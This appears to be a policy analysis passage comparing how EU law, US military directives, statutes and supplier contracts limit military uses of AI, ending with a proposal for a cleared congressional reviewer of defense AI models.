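The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the most detailed AI statute in force, does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. Its drafters explained in the preamble that national security remains the responsibility of each member state under the EU treaties, and that they considered international law a better framework for military AI.

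The EU AI Act excludes only systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. It covers a system sold for both military and civilian purposes, and it covers a military system once someone uses it for policing or humanitarian work. The act's separate duties for makers of general-purpose models, such as documentation, apply to models sold in Europe even if an army is among the customers. A European defense ministry that bought an ordinary chatbot would therefore get a product whose developer had met those duties. The developer of a version built solely for the ministry would argue that the duties did not apply, and no rule in the act would keep the ministry from using either version to rank targets. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI also excludes national defense.

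### Weighing law against contract

The public limits differ less in their aims than in who controls them.

| Limit | Who can change it | Who checks | When outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon leadership, alone or on the president's order | The officials who approve the weapons | Congress within 30 days of a change or waiver |
| Model-assessment framework | Congress sets the duty, and the Pentagon writes the content | A Pentagon team | Committee briefings at milestones; major assessments due by January 2028 |
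| Rules on bought data | The defense secretary and the attorney general | Agency lawyers, inspectors general and congressional committees | Often when a senator or reporter asks |
| Export terms on armed drones | The US government with each buyer | American officials in the buyer's country | At inspections, mostly about storage |
| Senate draft on autonomous weapons, if enacted | Congress | The Pentagon, including its test office | Depends on what it reports from the incident repository |

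Contracts can change much faster than laws or military directives, which matters a lot when a model's abilities change every few months. OpenAI and the Pentagon added their language on surveillance within days of a public outcry, while the House bill on purchased data died after years of argument. A supplier can also back up a contract term with a technical filter, whereas a statute has no built-in technical enforcement.

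A statute can reach further than a supplier's own limits. Anthropic's two bans covered only Anthropic's model, and the Pentagon moved the work to other companies. A statute that forbade ranking people for strikes without human approval would cover every supplier on the classified networks, along with any integrator and any model the Pentagon trained itself. It would also limit use under existing contracts without negotiation, because a clause that permits "all lawful purposes" stops permitting a use once Congress makes it unlawful. The Pentagon could not get around the limit by excluding a supplier, since no supplier would be refusing anything.

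Congress could also weaken suppliers' limits by requiring "any lawful use" terms in every defense contract for AI. A supplier's ban on a particular use would then have less standing than it does now. Companies that tie their limits to law and policy depend on both Congress and the Pentagon to keep those limits in place.

The executive's power to interpret its own limits is harder to fix. Most of the provisions in force or in draft depend on words such as "appropriate", which courts rarely get to define. A plaintiff must show an injury, and a person named in a classified profile may never find out. Members of Congress can demand answers, but they depend on the notices the Pentagon sends them. Careful drafting helps, as it does in a contract. For example, the Senate's requirement to keep targeting records would give an inspector general evidence to check.

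Congress could also create a single reviewer, with security clearance, for every company's model, which suppliers would struggle to negotiate contract by contract. One section of an authorization act could set up the reviewer's office and require it to report breaches of law and of signed contract limits to the defense committees. The committees already receive notices about waivers for autonomous weapons, so this would extend a reporting arrangement the Pentagon has accepted. The office would still report breaches only after they happened, unless Congress also gave it power to pause a use.
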